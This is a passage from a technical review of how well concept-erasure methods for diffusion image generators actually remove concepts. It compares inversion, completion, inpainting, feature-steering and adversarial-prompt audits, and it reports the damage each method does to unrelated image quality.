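A random network contains no information about Taylor Swift's face, so every recovery here is a false positive. More accurate inversion produced more of them, as the reversibility argument predicts. The second row shows results for the method used in the earlier version of the audit, so that version's high recovery rates can't by themselves show that an erased concept survived. The same limit applies to the other studies that inverted and regenerated with a single model.

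Starting from a partly noised picture reduced the false positives somewhat. In *There and Back Again*, Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024) had traced the difference between inverted latents and real noise to the first inversion steps. They found that replacing those steps with ordinary noising made the latents less correlated. Even with this kind of start, the random network still recovered Taylor Swift in 60 percent of cases, so most of the false positives had another cause.

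#### The check on size

That cause seems to be the shrinking that the zero-predicting denoiser shows in its purest form. On the way from a picture to its seed, a latent should approach the size of random noise. Xiang and colleagues measure its size by the sum of its squared values, $\|z_t\|^2$. For an ordinary noisy version of the picture, this would average

$$m_t=\bar\alpha_t\,\|z_0\|^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)\,k ,$$

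where $k$ is the number of values in the latent. In Stable Diffusion the latents roughly follow this curve, but in the random network their size moves in the opposite direction. The newer audit therefore penalizes latents whose size falls far below $m_t$. With the penalty, recovery from the random network drops to zero for both concepts, while every erased model in the audit still scores at least 46 percent.

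This shows that the erased models' scores don't come from shrinking a picture and enlarging it again, which answers the crudest version of the objection.

But the check is, as Xiang and colleagues acknowledge, a weak energy-based criterion. It doesn't measure the pattern of values in the latent, which is where information about a particular picture would be. It also penalizes a latent only when its size falls more than ten standard deviations below the expected value. At the noisiest level, a Stable Diffusion latent can be nearly 6 percent shorter than typical noise without penalty.

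In the unedited model, the paths with and without the penalty almost coincide, so the penalty apparently has little effect. It may have just as little effect in erased models, since they are still working denoisers. If so, the check can detect a network that can't denoise at all, but it is little help in determining what has been erased from a working one. The published size curves cover the unedited model and the random network, but no erased model.

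The random-network control also covers only one style and one celebrity, while the audit tested SalUn, EraseDiff and Scissorhands on other concepts. The reversibility argument applies to any concept. A random network would therefore probably give false positives for churches too, and the check would probably remove them, but nobody has reported that result.

### The shuffled church

Rusanovsky and colleagues had already considered whether inversion is too powerful for this purpose. They cut a church picture into small patches and shuffled them. Using a model from which churches had been erased, they then inverted and regenerated the scrambled picture, and put the patches back in order. Enough of the church survived that the picture's CLIP similarity to the word "church" fell by only 10 percent, even though a classifier's score for "church" fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001.

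They argue that the test can still discriminate, because the scrambled picture did worse. Its reconstruction reached only 15 decibels, or a typical pixel error of about 18 percent of the brightness range. Its seed was less likely, with a negative log-likelihood of about 23,890, compared with 23,050 for the intact church.

The likelihood gap is large compared with the normal variation between random seeds. Random noise of this size has an average negative log-likelihood of about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. The intact church's seed is about two standard deviations below that average, while the scrambled one's is seven above it, a value random sampling would practically never produce. The seed's likelihood can therefore sometimes show that a picture is unlike those the model normally generates, even when inversion partly reproduces it.

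However, this is one picture, and a mosaic of shuffled patches would be unlikely under almost any image generator. But a model trained without churches would still have learned about walls, windows and sky, so an ordinary seed might reproduce a church. The comparison also leaves out the unedited model, under which the scrambled picture might be just as unlikely.

The likelihood can also mislead in the other direction. Rusanovsky and colleagues generated a picture from a very unlikely seed and then inverted it. The new seed had a reasonable likelihood, but the reconstruction's quality was only 19.6 decibels. They also found that too much refinement during inversion sharply changed the likelihoods and made reconstructions worse. For one church picture, quality fell from 26.3 to 16.9 decibels. The seed's likelihood therefore depends partly on the inversion method, so it makes sense to compare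 models only under the same method and to look at likelihood and quality together.

### A model trained without the concept

A random network is a poor control for a model from which churches have been erased, because it hasn't learned anything else either. A fairer control would be a model trained in the same way on the same data, except for the pictures of churches. If inversion rebuilt church pictures as often with that model as with the erased one, rebuilding them would not be evidence that the concept had survived erasure.

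Such a control would also show whether the test can detect forgetting at all. Let $R$ be the recovery rate on the same pictures. One could then calculate

$$\frac{R_{\text{erased}}-R_{\text{never trained}}}{R_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{never trained}}} .$$

A value near 0 means the erased model behaves like one that never learned the concept, and a value near 1 means it behaves like the original. If the original model and the one that never learned the concept have about the same rate, the denominator is close to zero and the test can't distinguish a model that learned the concept from one that didn't.

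None of the three inversion studies of erased models includes this control. Training another Stable Diffusion would be very expensive, and filtering every church from its training data would be difficult. But when Fan and colleagues developed SalUn, they retrained a smaller diffusion model on CIFAR-10 without airplanes. Inverting airplane pictures with a model like that would be informative and take little compute.

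The closest published result comes from research on a different problem, generating new kinds of pictures without retraining a model. In *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) used deterministic inversion on pictures of churches, people and galaxies with a model trained only on dog faces. The model could reconstruct the pictures accurately, even though it generates dogs when it starts from ordinary random noise.

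This strongly supports the third view. The dog model, unlike the random network, is a competent denoiser. It has almost certainly had no chance to learn what a church looks like, yet it can rebuild one from an inverted latent. When Zhu and colleagues made sampling more random, reconstructed human faces gradually turned into dogs. The latent determines the picture only as long as nothing disturbs the sampling path; otherwise the output reflects what the model learned in training.

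The dog model also casts doubt on both ways of checking seeds by size. The likelihood formula of Rusanovsky and colleagues depends only on a seed's length. The distances Zhu and colleagues report between seeds imply an average length of about 431 for dogs and 432 for churches, compared with 443 for random noise. By that measure, the churches are slightly more plausible than the dogs the model was trained on.

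The pattern of values does differ, since a simple linear classifier trained on the seeds could tell churches from dogs with 99 percent accuracy and human faces from dogs with 97 percent. This suggests that testers should look at more than length. But Zhu and colleagues also found that inverted seeds keep faint visual traces of their pictures, so the classifier may be picking up differences in color or layout rather than whether the model has seen churches before. Applying the classifier to a model trained on both dogs and churches would help separate these explanations.

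The experiment is a limited control for erasure. The dog model works directly on pixels, takes no text, and never had its weights edited. Its results show that a working diffusion model can rebuild a concept it never learned, but not how often a version of Stable Diffusion without churches would do so.

### Supplying a direction instead of a picture

If a returned picture can't settle the question, another option is to look for traces of the concept inside the network. Shi and colleagues tried this in a different kind of audit. They used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognizable, such as fur.

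To find the features for cats, they gave the original and erased models pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "a cat on a busy sidewalk" and "a dog on a busy sidewalk". They trained the autoencoders only on the original model's activity, then looked for features that responded to "cat" in the original model but less in the erased one. Finally, they had the erased model generate images from random noise while they added the original model's response on about 30 of these features. As a control, they added the same values to randomly chosen features.

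The audit covered 13 concepts and six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 78 combinations, 67 suppressed the concept well enough to test. Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if its detection rate was at least 20 points above the rate with random features and the difference was significant in a paired statistical test. Recovery succeeded in 26 of 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but in only 5 of 19 for artistic styles and 9 of 20 for copyrighted characters and logos. Shi and colleagues call the comparison exploratory because these counts take the better result from two ways of choosing where in the network to intervene, and because some design choices drew on earlier test results.

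#### What the direction brings with it

The added signal contains much less information than an inverted image. It is a fixed direction, the same at every location in the image, for every prompt and every random start, so it can't specify where a cat's ears go. When a whole cat appears in a sensible place, the erased model must have supplied much of the cat's structure.

The signal is also biased toward cats, because it comes from the original model's response to them. In an earlier version of the audit, Shi and colleagues added it to an erased model given prompts about dogs. A detector found cats in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with 3 of 40 when they added random features instead. With prompts about trucks, the detector found cats in only 5 of 40 pictures. The signal can therefore add a cat that the prompt doesn't mention, at least when the prompt describes a similar animal.

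Another comparison makes it seem less likely that the erased model still had the knowledge and only needed a cue. When Shi and colleagues boosted features whose response to the concept had survived erasure, the concept appeared in only 4 percent of pictures on average, compared with 22 percent for the features that erasure had weakened and 2 percent for random ones. Recovery depended on restoring what erasure had reduced. The later layers could apparently still use that signal, but the erased model may still have lost an important part of its ability to produce the concept by itself.

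Detectors also accepted some poor pictures. Recovered bicycles often appeared as repeated frames that displaced the requested person. In a small check of cats erased with UCE, human judges recognized a cat in 12 of 20 pictures with the added signal and 2 of 20 with random features. A rerun with everything fixed in advance gave 7 detections in 48 pictures with the signal and none with random features. This result was below the audit's own threshold for recovery. On the newer generator FLUX.1-schnell, with the dog breed English springer erased, the signal produced 11 detections in 48 pictures, compared with 8 for random features.

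#### Whether image training would leave fewer traces

The audit omits SalUn, EraseDiff, Scissorhands and Selective Amnesia, so it doesn't show whether image-trained models differ. The most useful hint comes from comparing ESD-x, which edits cross-attention, with ESD-u, which edits the other layers, as several image-trained methods do. The table shows detection rates for the objects and nudity for both methods and for UCE, which also edits cross-attention. An ImageNet classifier detected cats, ML-Decoder detected the other objects and NudeNet detected nudity. With random features, none of these rates was above 8 percent.

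| Concept | ESD-x | UCE | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 74% | 76% | 10% |
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Truck | 96% | 62% | 79% |
| Fire hydrant | 69% | 92% | 18% |
| Nudity | 71% | 59% | 48% |

Cats and fire hydrants were much harder to bring back after ESD-u, which suggests that changing layers outside cross-attention can weaken the model's ability to use the signal, though the results for bicycles and trucks show that it doesn't always. Both variants train on the concept's name, so the difference comes from the layers, not from using pictures. Testing whether pictures also matter would require running the audit on an image-trained model and a text-keyed model with the same layers trained.

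## Tests in which the model must complete the picture: partial images and image prompts

A tester can also hide part of an image, by covering it with noise or cutting it out, and see what the erased model fills in. The model can't copy the missing part from the input, so what it generates there has to come from its weights.

Bayes' rule shows how much the input decides and how much the weights decide. Given a noisy latent $z_t$, a model that had learned the distribution of pictures $p(z_0)$ perfectly would finish it by sampling from

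$$p(z_0\mid z_t)\;\propto\;p(z_0)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0\|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right).$$

The exponential measures how well a finished picture fits the input. With more noise, more pictures fit about equally well, so the choice among them depends more on $p(z_0)$.

### Letting the original model start the drawing

Lu and colleagues call their version of this test *diffusion completion*. The unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model runs the rest. They tested seven erasure methods on ten objects, including churches, tench and golf balls, and on the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol.

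These tests were meant to distinguish guidance-based avoidance from destruction-based removal. If a model draws something else when asked for a dog, it may have lost the concept or only stopped following the word. The substitute picture doesn't show which, because diffusion models also draw coherent pictures when the prompt is a random string of letters. The published version of the paper defines destruction as lowering the concept's *unconditional* likelihood, which is close to removing it from the image prior.

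The table gives the share of outputs that a ResNet-50 classifier assigned to the erased concept. According to the appendix, these averages cover only the objects.

| Method | Training signal | Prompt only | Original draws 5 steps | Original draws 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | – | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| Gradient ascent | Pictures | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Task vectors | Pictures | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% |
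| STEREO | Name and adversarial prompts | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% |
| ESD-u | Name | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% |
| RECE | Name | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% |
| ESD-x | Name | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% |
| UCE | Name | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% |

(RECE repeatedly finds text embeddings that still produce the concept and removes them with a direct edit to the weights.)

The two methods that train on pictures have the lowest rates in both completion columns. Gradient ascent and ESD-u are nearly tied on plain prompts, but when the original model runs the first 10 steps, ESD-u completes the concept more than ten times as often as gradient ascent. Among the tests that supply visual content, this is the strongest evidence that training on pictures erases a concept more thoroughly than training on names.

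The training inputs may explain the gap. ESD trains on pictures generated by the model being edited, so presumably they look less like churches as the erasure progresses, and the model gets little training in steering away from a partly formed church. Gradient ascent and task vectors train the denoiser on noisy images of churches throughout, which is roughly the input it receives in the completion test.

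The result is also limited because the test conditions are close to the training conditions. The gradient ascent model was trained on images paired with their prompts, and according to the project page, the recoveries used the original prompt. A model could score 3.2 percent by failing to complete churches only when the prompt mentions one. Testing completion with the null prompt would distinguish this from a change to the image prior, but the study doesn't report that test.

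STEREO's rate is about the same as that of task vectors at 5 steps but more than three times as high at 10, so testing at a single setting can make a method look more thorough than it is. STEREO had also become about as bad at unrelated concepts as gradient ascent, so general damage alone probably doesn't explain gradient ascent's low rate. A more direct check would be to have the same erased models finish pictures of things they were supposed to keep, because a heavily altered denoiser might be bad at completing the original model's partial images whatever they show.

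### How much the first steps give away

With Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule, the emerging picture has roughly 12 percent of its final strength after 5 of 50 steps and 19 percent after 10. But averaging over an 8 × 8 patch of the latent, which corresponds to 64 × 64 pixels, cuts the noise by a factor of eight. A uniform shape of that size is then about as strong as the remaining noise after 5 steps and one and a half times as strong after 10. The erased model therefore receives a rough layout with almost no detail.

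In a small control experiment, Sen Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (*Unlearning or Concealment?*, 2024) tested whether a model that has not been trained on the concept could finish a picture from such a layout. The inversion studies lack a control of this kind. They fine-tuned two copies of Stable Diffusion on a collection of flower pictures, leaving the desert rose out of one copy's training set. The copy trained with desert roses started a picture of one, and the other copy finished it. When the first copy ran less than about 55 percent of the steps, the result was abstract. When it ran more, the second copy produced a desert rose, which Sen Sharma and colleagues interpret as upscaling what was already there.

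The completion test by Lu and colleagues supplied only 10 or 20 percent of the steps. If the threshold is similar for other concepts, a model that lacked those concepts would not achieve the high rates seen for UCE and ESD.

However, the control is one flower with one prompt, apparently judged by eye. Both copies also started as Stable Diffusion, which had probably been trained on images of desert roses. If so, the second copy started with the concept, and its failures below 55 percent suggest that some fine-tuning on other flowers is enough to hide a concept from this test. The low rates for gradient ascent and task vectors could then also mean that the concepts were hidden rather than erased. A high completion rate at 10 steps is fairly good evidence that a concept survives, but a low one is weaker evidence that it is gone.

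#### Other methods under the same test

Sen Sharma and colleagues also used completion to test five erasure methods. After the original model had run a quarter of the steps, a model that had unlearned Van Gogh with ESD-x painted in his style again. A model edited with the method from *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* drew a dragon in the style of the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski, a style it was supposed to have forgotten. Of the methods tested this way, that one is the most similar to Selective Amnesia. The researchers conclude that existing methods mostly conceal concepts.

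The scores behind this conclusion are harder to use than the pictures. One score comes from a classifier trained to tell the original model's images from the erased model's. The published formula for forgetting gives a higher value when outputs look more like the erased model's, but in the results tables a high value means failure. The supplied shares also go up to 55 percent, and at that level even the control model could complete the desert rose. The paper describes the same sample images from SDD, a self-distillation method, as both successful forgetting and leakage.

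Its first proposition is that the erased concept returns with high probability for some share of the steps between none and all. This is surely true, but it would also be true of a model that had never learned the concept, because after nearly all the steps the model is given a nearly finished picture. The important measure is the smallest share at which the concept returns.

Of the five methods, only SafeGen trains without using the concept's name. The evidence against it is a few sample images in which it failed to block nudity, and no recovery rate is reported.

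Neither study tested SalUn, EraseDiff, Scissorhands or Selective Amnesia, so we can only guess from their loss functions how they would perform. SalUn and EraseDiff might fail to complete the erased concept when the prompt names it, but still complete it under the null prompt. Scissorhands may behave more like the gradient ascent model on these tests, because its repair stage includes gradient ascent. There is less reason to expect Selective Amnesia to avoid completing a half-drawn church, since it never trains on one.

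### Filling a hole

In *inpainting*, the model fills in a missing region of an otherwise intact picture. In principle, this is a good test of the prior, because the missing region contains nothing to copy. Lu and colleagues generated pictures of each concept with the original model, masked a square in the center and had the erased models fill it.

The table shows how often the ResNet-50 recognized the concept in the whole picture, and the CLIP similarity between the filled region and the concept's name.

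| Model | Recognized in the whole picture | CLIP score inside the hole |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 77.7% | 29.5 |
| UCE | 69.1% | 26.9 |
| ESD-x | 69.1% | 26.8 |
| ESD-u | 68.5% | 23.9 |
| RECE | 68.2% | 26.3 |
| Task vectors | 66.8% | 25.9 |
| STEREO | 63.8% | 22.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 61.7% | 24.8 |

All seven erased models lie between 61.7 and 69.1 percent, a much smaller spread than in the completion test. The hole is 225 pixels wide in a 512-pixel-wide picture, so it covers only 19 percent of the area. The classifier also sees the other 81 percent, which comes from the original picture of the concept, and a church, for example, is usually still recognizable with its middle missing.

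To compare the methods, we need to know how often the classifier would recognize the concept with the hole simply painted gray, which the study doesn't report. If that rate were 60 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, filling the hole correctly would add about 18 points. UCE would keep half of that gain and gradient ascent a tenth, which is a large difference. If the rate were 40 percent, the same raw numbers would show only modest differences between the methods.

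The effect probably also varies between objects. A centered golf ball may fit almost entirely inside the hole, while a church or an airliner extends well beyond it.

The CLIP scores avoid this problem because they are computed only inside the hole, but they rank the methods differently. STEREO and ESD-u have the lowest scores, and task vectors score higher than both. In the sample pictures, the task-vector model fills in a recognizable part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, although it had resisted learned text embeddings. Gradient ascent and STEREO produce mostly incoherent results. Inpainting therefore supports the claim that training on images erases concepts more deeply for gradient ascent, but much less so for task vectors. A low score could also mean that a damaged model filled the hole with nonsense.

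### Adding noise along the way

Another test in the study gives the erased model the ordinary prompt but no picture. The model starts from random noise, and the tester adds more noise after each denoising step. Lu and colleagues reason that if erasure only steers the model away from the concept, the added noise may push it back onto a path to the concept.

The classifier recognized the concept in 30.7 percent of cases for ESD-x, 27.7 percent for ESD-u, 21.9 percent for UCE, 13.0 percent for RECE, 11.0 percent for task vectors, 2.7 percent for gradient ascent and 1.1 percent for STEREO. Each case was the best of 24 attempts, chosen by CLIP similarity to the concept, which inflates the rates. If a model had a 1 percent chance of drawing the concept on each independent attempt, and CLIP always picked out the success, the best of 24 would show the concept 21 percent of the time. Under the same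 assumptions, gradient ascent's 2.7 percent corresponds to about one success in 900 attempts.

A smaller comparison in the appendix, which left out gradient ascent and task vectors, produced a more striking result. With standard samplers that add the usual amount of random noise, the concept appeared in about 13 to 14 percent of outputs for ESD-u, 20 to 21 percent for ESD-x and 17 to 18 percent for UCE. With deterministic sampling, the rate was close to zero. No photograph, half-drawn picture or signal from the original model could have supplied the concept, so it must have come from the erased model's weights, and recovering it took little more than a change of sampler.

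The study also sketches a proof that added noise gives the concept a nonzero chance of returning. The proof assumes that the erased model retains traces of the concept, so it can't be used to show that such traces exist. The test is useful because of its measured rates, since enough random noise could give almost any model a nonzero chance of producing almost any picture.

The published study adds a test that guides image generation with a small classifier trained to recognize the concept in noisy latents. This test recovered traces of concepts even in models that had resisted other tests. But some of the recovered detail may come from the classifier, which has itself learned what the concept looks like.

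Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods avoid concepts rather than destroy them. They also say the division isn't absolute. In their results, for example, task vectors did well in completion, less well with added noise, and poorly in some of the inpainting examples.

### A training loss that resembles completion

*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the model on a task very close to completion. It pairs each picture of the concept with an edited version in which the concept is missing. For Van Gogh, the edited version is a realistic rendering of the same scene, and for Taylor Swift it shows someone else's face with the same pose and expression.

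Write $z^{\text{src}}$ for the latent of the original picture and $z^{\text{ref}}$ for that of its counterpart. The denoiser receives a noisy version of the original, and the loss asks it to predict

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\frac{z_t^{\text{src}}-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z^{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}=\epsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\big(z^{\text{src}}-z^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

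If the denoiser predicts this target exactly, its estimate of the finished picture is the counterpart. SafeGen uses a similar target to turn nudity into a mosaic. Unlike SafeGen, VisualErase applies the target under both the picture's prompt and the null prompt, with equal weight, so it is explicitly designed for null-prompt erasure.

Like the other losses, though, this one is weak at high noise levels. The squared error in the predicted noise equals the squared error in the predicted image multiplied by $\bar\alpha_t/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$. This factor is 1 when the signal share $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5, but only about 0.04 after 10 of 50 sampling steps.

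Xiang and colleagues tested the method with six text-based attacks and their own text-free inversion audit. After erasure, a style classifier never recognized Van Gogh in any of the seven tests. FID on ordinary captions rose only from 14.0 to 14.7. So a method can score zero on the audit while the model still generates good images, which no method in the earlier audits achieved.

It's less clear what the zero means. Exact inversion would have returned the supplied picture, so the inversion probably became inaccurate, perhaps because the denoiser now moves noisy Van Gogh images toward a different picture, as intended. But none of the seven attacks has the erased model finish a picture that the original model began. Such a test would show more directly whether VisualErase also changes the early steps, where its training signal is weak.

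### Picture features through an adapter

Half-drawn and masked pictures still give the model a layout. An image prompt doesn't have to. *IP-Adapter* (2023) describes a common way to supply one, an add-on with about 22 million parameters. For every cross-attention layer that reads the text, the adapter adds another that reads features from a reference picture. As *StoryMaker* (2024) writes it, the layer's output becomes

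$$Z_{\text{new}}=\text{Attention}(Q,K_{\text{text}},V_{\text{text}})+\gamma\,\text{Attention}(Q,K_{\text{image}},V_{\text{image}}),$$

where $Q$ holds the queries from the half-finished picture and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the reference counts. Two new matrices turn the image features into keys and values, and these matrices are the only weights in the formula that training changes.

An image prompt gives the model far less information than a latent does. The image prompt that Li and colleagues use for Co-Erasing consists of four vectors of 768 numbers each, or about 3,000 numbers. A Stable Diffusion latent has about 16,000, each belonging to a particular place in the picture. Li and colleagues chose this form of image prompt because they wanted the image to convey the concept rather than its structure and texture.

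The adapter also bypasses some erasures entirely, because its image term has its own key and value matrices, which UCE doesn't edit. A model erased with UCE should therefore follow a church picture almost as well as the original model. Methods that edit self-attention and convolution layers have a better chance of resisting the image prompt, because those layers process the image being generated whether the guidance comes from text or a picture. If SalUn or EraseDiff changed the image prior, an adapter test with an empty text prompt should show it.

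*IP-Adapter* reports that an adapter trained on a base model also works on models fine-tuned from it. This makes the test easy to run on an erased model, but the adapter's matrices were trained alongside the original model, which could still draw churches. The adapter may therefore contain some of the knowledge needed to turn church features into a church. This is less of a problem than with an inverted latent, because the adapter can't specify a whole picture, but the test would still need the same adapter attached to a model that never learned the concept, for comparison.

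Published work comes close to an adapter test but does not include one. In *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that adversarially altered reference pictures, used with the original text prompts, revived erased concepts across ten methods more effectively than earlier attacks. They call these pictures image prompts, but the pictures enter the model as latents rather than through an adapter, so the result is little evidence about adapters. The benchmark by Weng and colleagues has no adapter test and covers only methods that use text to specify the concept to erase. Co-Erasing, which trains through an image branch, would be an obvious candidate for an adapter test.

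No published study appears to compare concept erasure trained on images with erasure based on text prompts when an adapter supplies an image prompt. There also appear to be no published tests in which models treated with SalUn, EraseDiff, Scissorhands or Selective Amnesia must complete a partial image.

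## What deeper removal costs, and whether retraining undoes it

After gradient ascent or task-vector erasure, models rarely finished a picture of the erased concept that the original model had started. Training on pictures may have removed the concept, or made the models worse at drawing in general. Lu and colleagues tested the same kinds of models for this general damage. For each of 13 erased concepts, they generated ten pictures of each of the other 12 and counted how often a classifier recognized the concept named in the prompt.

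Accuracy on these unrelated concepts was 75.0 percent after UCE, 71.7 after RECE, 71.3 after ESD-x and 70.4 after ESD-u. It was only 60.4 after task vectors, 52.8 after STEREO and 52.2 after gradient ascent. The results include no figure for the unedited model, but in the completion test the classifier recognized 78 percent of that model's pictures. If that is a fair baseline, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on concepts the model was supposed to keep by about a third.

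Damage of that size doesn't explain the completion result by itself. A model that had lost a third of its ability on every concept would still complete the erased concept about half the time, far more often than the gradient ascent models did. But the damage may be uneven. The other 12 concepts include French horns, parachutes and Picasso's style, which look nothing like a church, so a model could draw most of them and still fail at every castle and chapel.

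Each method also ran at only one strength. A fairer test would strengthen ESD-u until its accuracy on unrelated concepts also fell to 52 percent, and then compare the completion rates.

### Why similar pictures suffer together

Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the ordinary training loss on the forget set, and $g_n$ the gradient on pictures of something else. A step of gradient ascent adds $\eta\,g_f$ to the weights. To first order, this changes the loss on the other pictures by

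$$\Delta L_n \approx \eta\; g_n^\top g_f .$$

If the product is positive, making the denoiser worse at the erased concept also makes it worse at the other pictures. The product is likely to be positive when the pictures look alike. Restoring a noisy golf ball means reconstructing round edges, a white surface and soft shading, and restoring an egg takes much the same work. The words "golf ball" and "egg" have much less in common, so an edit to the text input can probably separate them more easily.

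Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) provide some evidence in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that appearance matters more than category here. They took a model from which ESD-u had erased golf balls and trained it a little further, while blocking weight changes in directions that the model uses for a chosen set of other concepts. Then they fine-tuned it on related pictures without golf balls and checked at intervals whether it generated golf balls again.

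Without the extra training, golf balls returned at the first checkpoint, after 50 pictures. With it, they returned at the second checkpoint when the chosen set was other sports balls, and at the fourth when it was look-alikes such as ping-pong balls, pearls and eggs. Aladawi and colleagues conclude that the look-alikes share more features with golf balls. The result covers only one object and one erasure method. Their explanation is also incomplete, because the algorithm blocks directions only during its own training and doesn't constrain the later fine-tuning.

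### What independent tests find

SalUn, EraseDiff and Scissorhands get their best results in *UnlearnCanvas*. Its dataset shows 20 kinds of objects in 60 artistic styles, so a test can check whether erasing dogs harms the model's ability to generate cats or watercolors. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on this dataset, erased one style or object at a time, and classified the output with a vision transformer. They left out Selective Amnesia because it takes too much computation.

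| Method (one object erased) | Erased object not recognized | Other objects recognized | Styles recognized | FID, objects and styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% | 61.1 |
| EraseDiff | 86.7% | 94.0% | 48.5% | 81.4 |
| Scissorhands | 80.7% | 81.2% | 68.0% | 119.3 |
| ESD | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% | 65.6 |
| UCE | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% | 182.0 |

All three image-trained methods kept far more of the other objects than ESD and UCE did, and SalUn kept almost all of them, but the three erased the target somewhat less often. When the task was to erase a combination, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, and keep everything else, ESD removed the combination 91 percent of the time but kept the style for other objects only 5 percent of the time. SalUn removed the combination 42 percent of the time and kept the style 62 percent of the time.

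A newer test reverses the ranking. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 17 methods or variants, then asked for harmless combinations, such as a green banana and a brown dog. They took the prompts from T2I-CompBench++, which scores colors, shapes, textures, positions and counts, and GenEval, which checks whether the right objects appear as described.

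| Model after erasing nudity | T2I-CompBench++ mean | GenEval mean | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.321 | 0.459 | 17.9 |
| UCE | 0.324 | 0.440 | 18.2 |
| ESD | 0.287 | 0.408 | 18.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.203 | 0.412 | 18.5 |
| SalUn | 0.166 | 0.137 | 23.0 |
| Scissorhands | 0.118 | 0.016 | 49.5 |
| EraseDiff | 0.052 | 0.016 | 73.1 |

On T2I-CompBench++, SalUn lost 48 percent of the original score, Scissorhands 63 percent and EraseDiff 84 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for ESD. Even when the prompt named a single object, SalUn's model drew it 33 percent of the time, down from 93 percent. Komaei Koma and colleagues found that SalUn and Scissorhands tended to produce repetitive backgrounds such as brick walls, while EraseDiff put a generic figure in the center regardless of the prompt. SalUn's FID rose by only about five points, so FID can greatly understate this damage.

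SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff all had a perfect erasure score on 200 prompts associated with nudity, compared with 93 percent for ESD. That test counts any image without nudity as a success, even if it has nothing to do with the prompt. The researchers therefore also rewrote the prompts without the nudity and used a question-answering model to score how well the images matched them. The score fell from 0.273 to 0.070 for SalUn, 0.053 for Scissorhands and 0.020 for EraseDiff, but only to 0.248 for ESD. This pattern of general damage is consistent with the inversion tests, in which the seed latents of ordinary images had drifted.

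The choice of retain set probably explains much of the conflict between the two benchmarks. The original nudity experiments used pictures of clothed people as retain sets, which do little to preserve the model's ability to draw bananas and dogs. When a benchmark uses a closed collection of styles and objects, a retain set can cover nearly everything it tests. SalUn's near-perfect retention on that benchmark may therefore not carry over to the much wider range of things Stable Diffusion can draw.

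The FIDs reported for EraseDiff differ widely, which suggests that settings matter too. Mansi and colleagues now record the full settings of each run on a public leaderboard, along with nine measures, including retention. This should make such differences easier to trace.

Damage to a model can also inflate its forgetting score when the task is to forget particular pictures instead of a concept. *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) reports that models trained with EraseDiff or gradient ascent produced pictures with low similarity to the forgotten ones, but attributes this to a severe loss of image quality. For models without text input, it proposes training mainly at middle noise levels, where forgetting was stable and did less harm.

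### Robustness without a retain set

*AEGIS*, a February 2026 paper, presents a text-keyed method that uses no retain set. The paper argues that a small retain set can't protect everything a large model has learned and may teach the model the erased concept again.

*AEGIS* modifies ESD in two ways. ESD pushes the model's prediction away from a fixed word, such as "nudity", whose embedding may be far from those of related words such as "erotic". *AEGIS* instead searches during training for a text embedding near the center of the whole group of related words and pushes the prediction away from that. It also trains against adversarial prompts, as AdvUnlearn does.

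To preserve other abilities, it penalizes the distance between the current weights $\theta$ and the original weights $\theta^*$. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erasure loss and $g_r=\theta-\theta^*$ the gradient of the penalty. When the two conflict, meaning that $g_e^\top g_r<0$, the method trains with

$$\hat g = g_e-\omega\,\frac{g_e^\top g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r ,$$

where $\omega$ starts at 0 and can rise to 1. At $\omega=1$, the formula removes the part of the erasure step that would carry the weights further from the original. Early in training, erasure has nearly free rein. Scissorhands uses the same kind of projection for the opposite purpose, to stop the repair stage from relearning the concept.

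The table gives the success rates of three searches for adversarial prompts on models with the concept of churches erased. P4D is the same general kind of search as UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Model after erasing churches | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AEGIS* | 6% | 28% | 8% | 19.1 |
| Scissorhands | 6% | 32% | 0% | 68.0 |
| STEREO | 28% | 42% | 18% | 20.6 |
| EraseDiff | 52% | 60% | 52% | 17.5 |
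| SalUn | 62% | 75% | 70% | 17.4 |

*AEGIS* resists attacks about as well as Scissorhands, with far less damage to ordinary pictures. For nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against *AEGIS*, which had an FID of 17.4, and 11.3 percent of the time against SalUn, which harmed ordinary pictures far more. Without the searched embedding, the attack's success rate against *AEGIS* rose to 52 percent. *AEGIS* was weaker on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where attacks succeeded 27 percent of the time for nudity and 16 percent for churches.

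These attacks all use text, so they don't show whether the model could still complete a half-drawn church.

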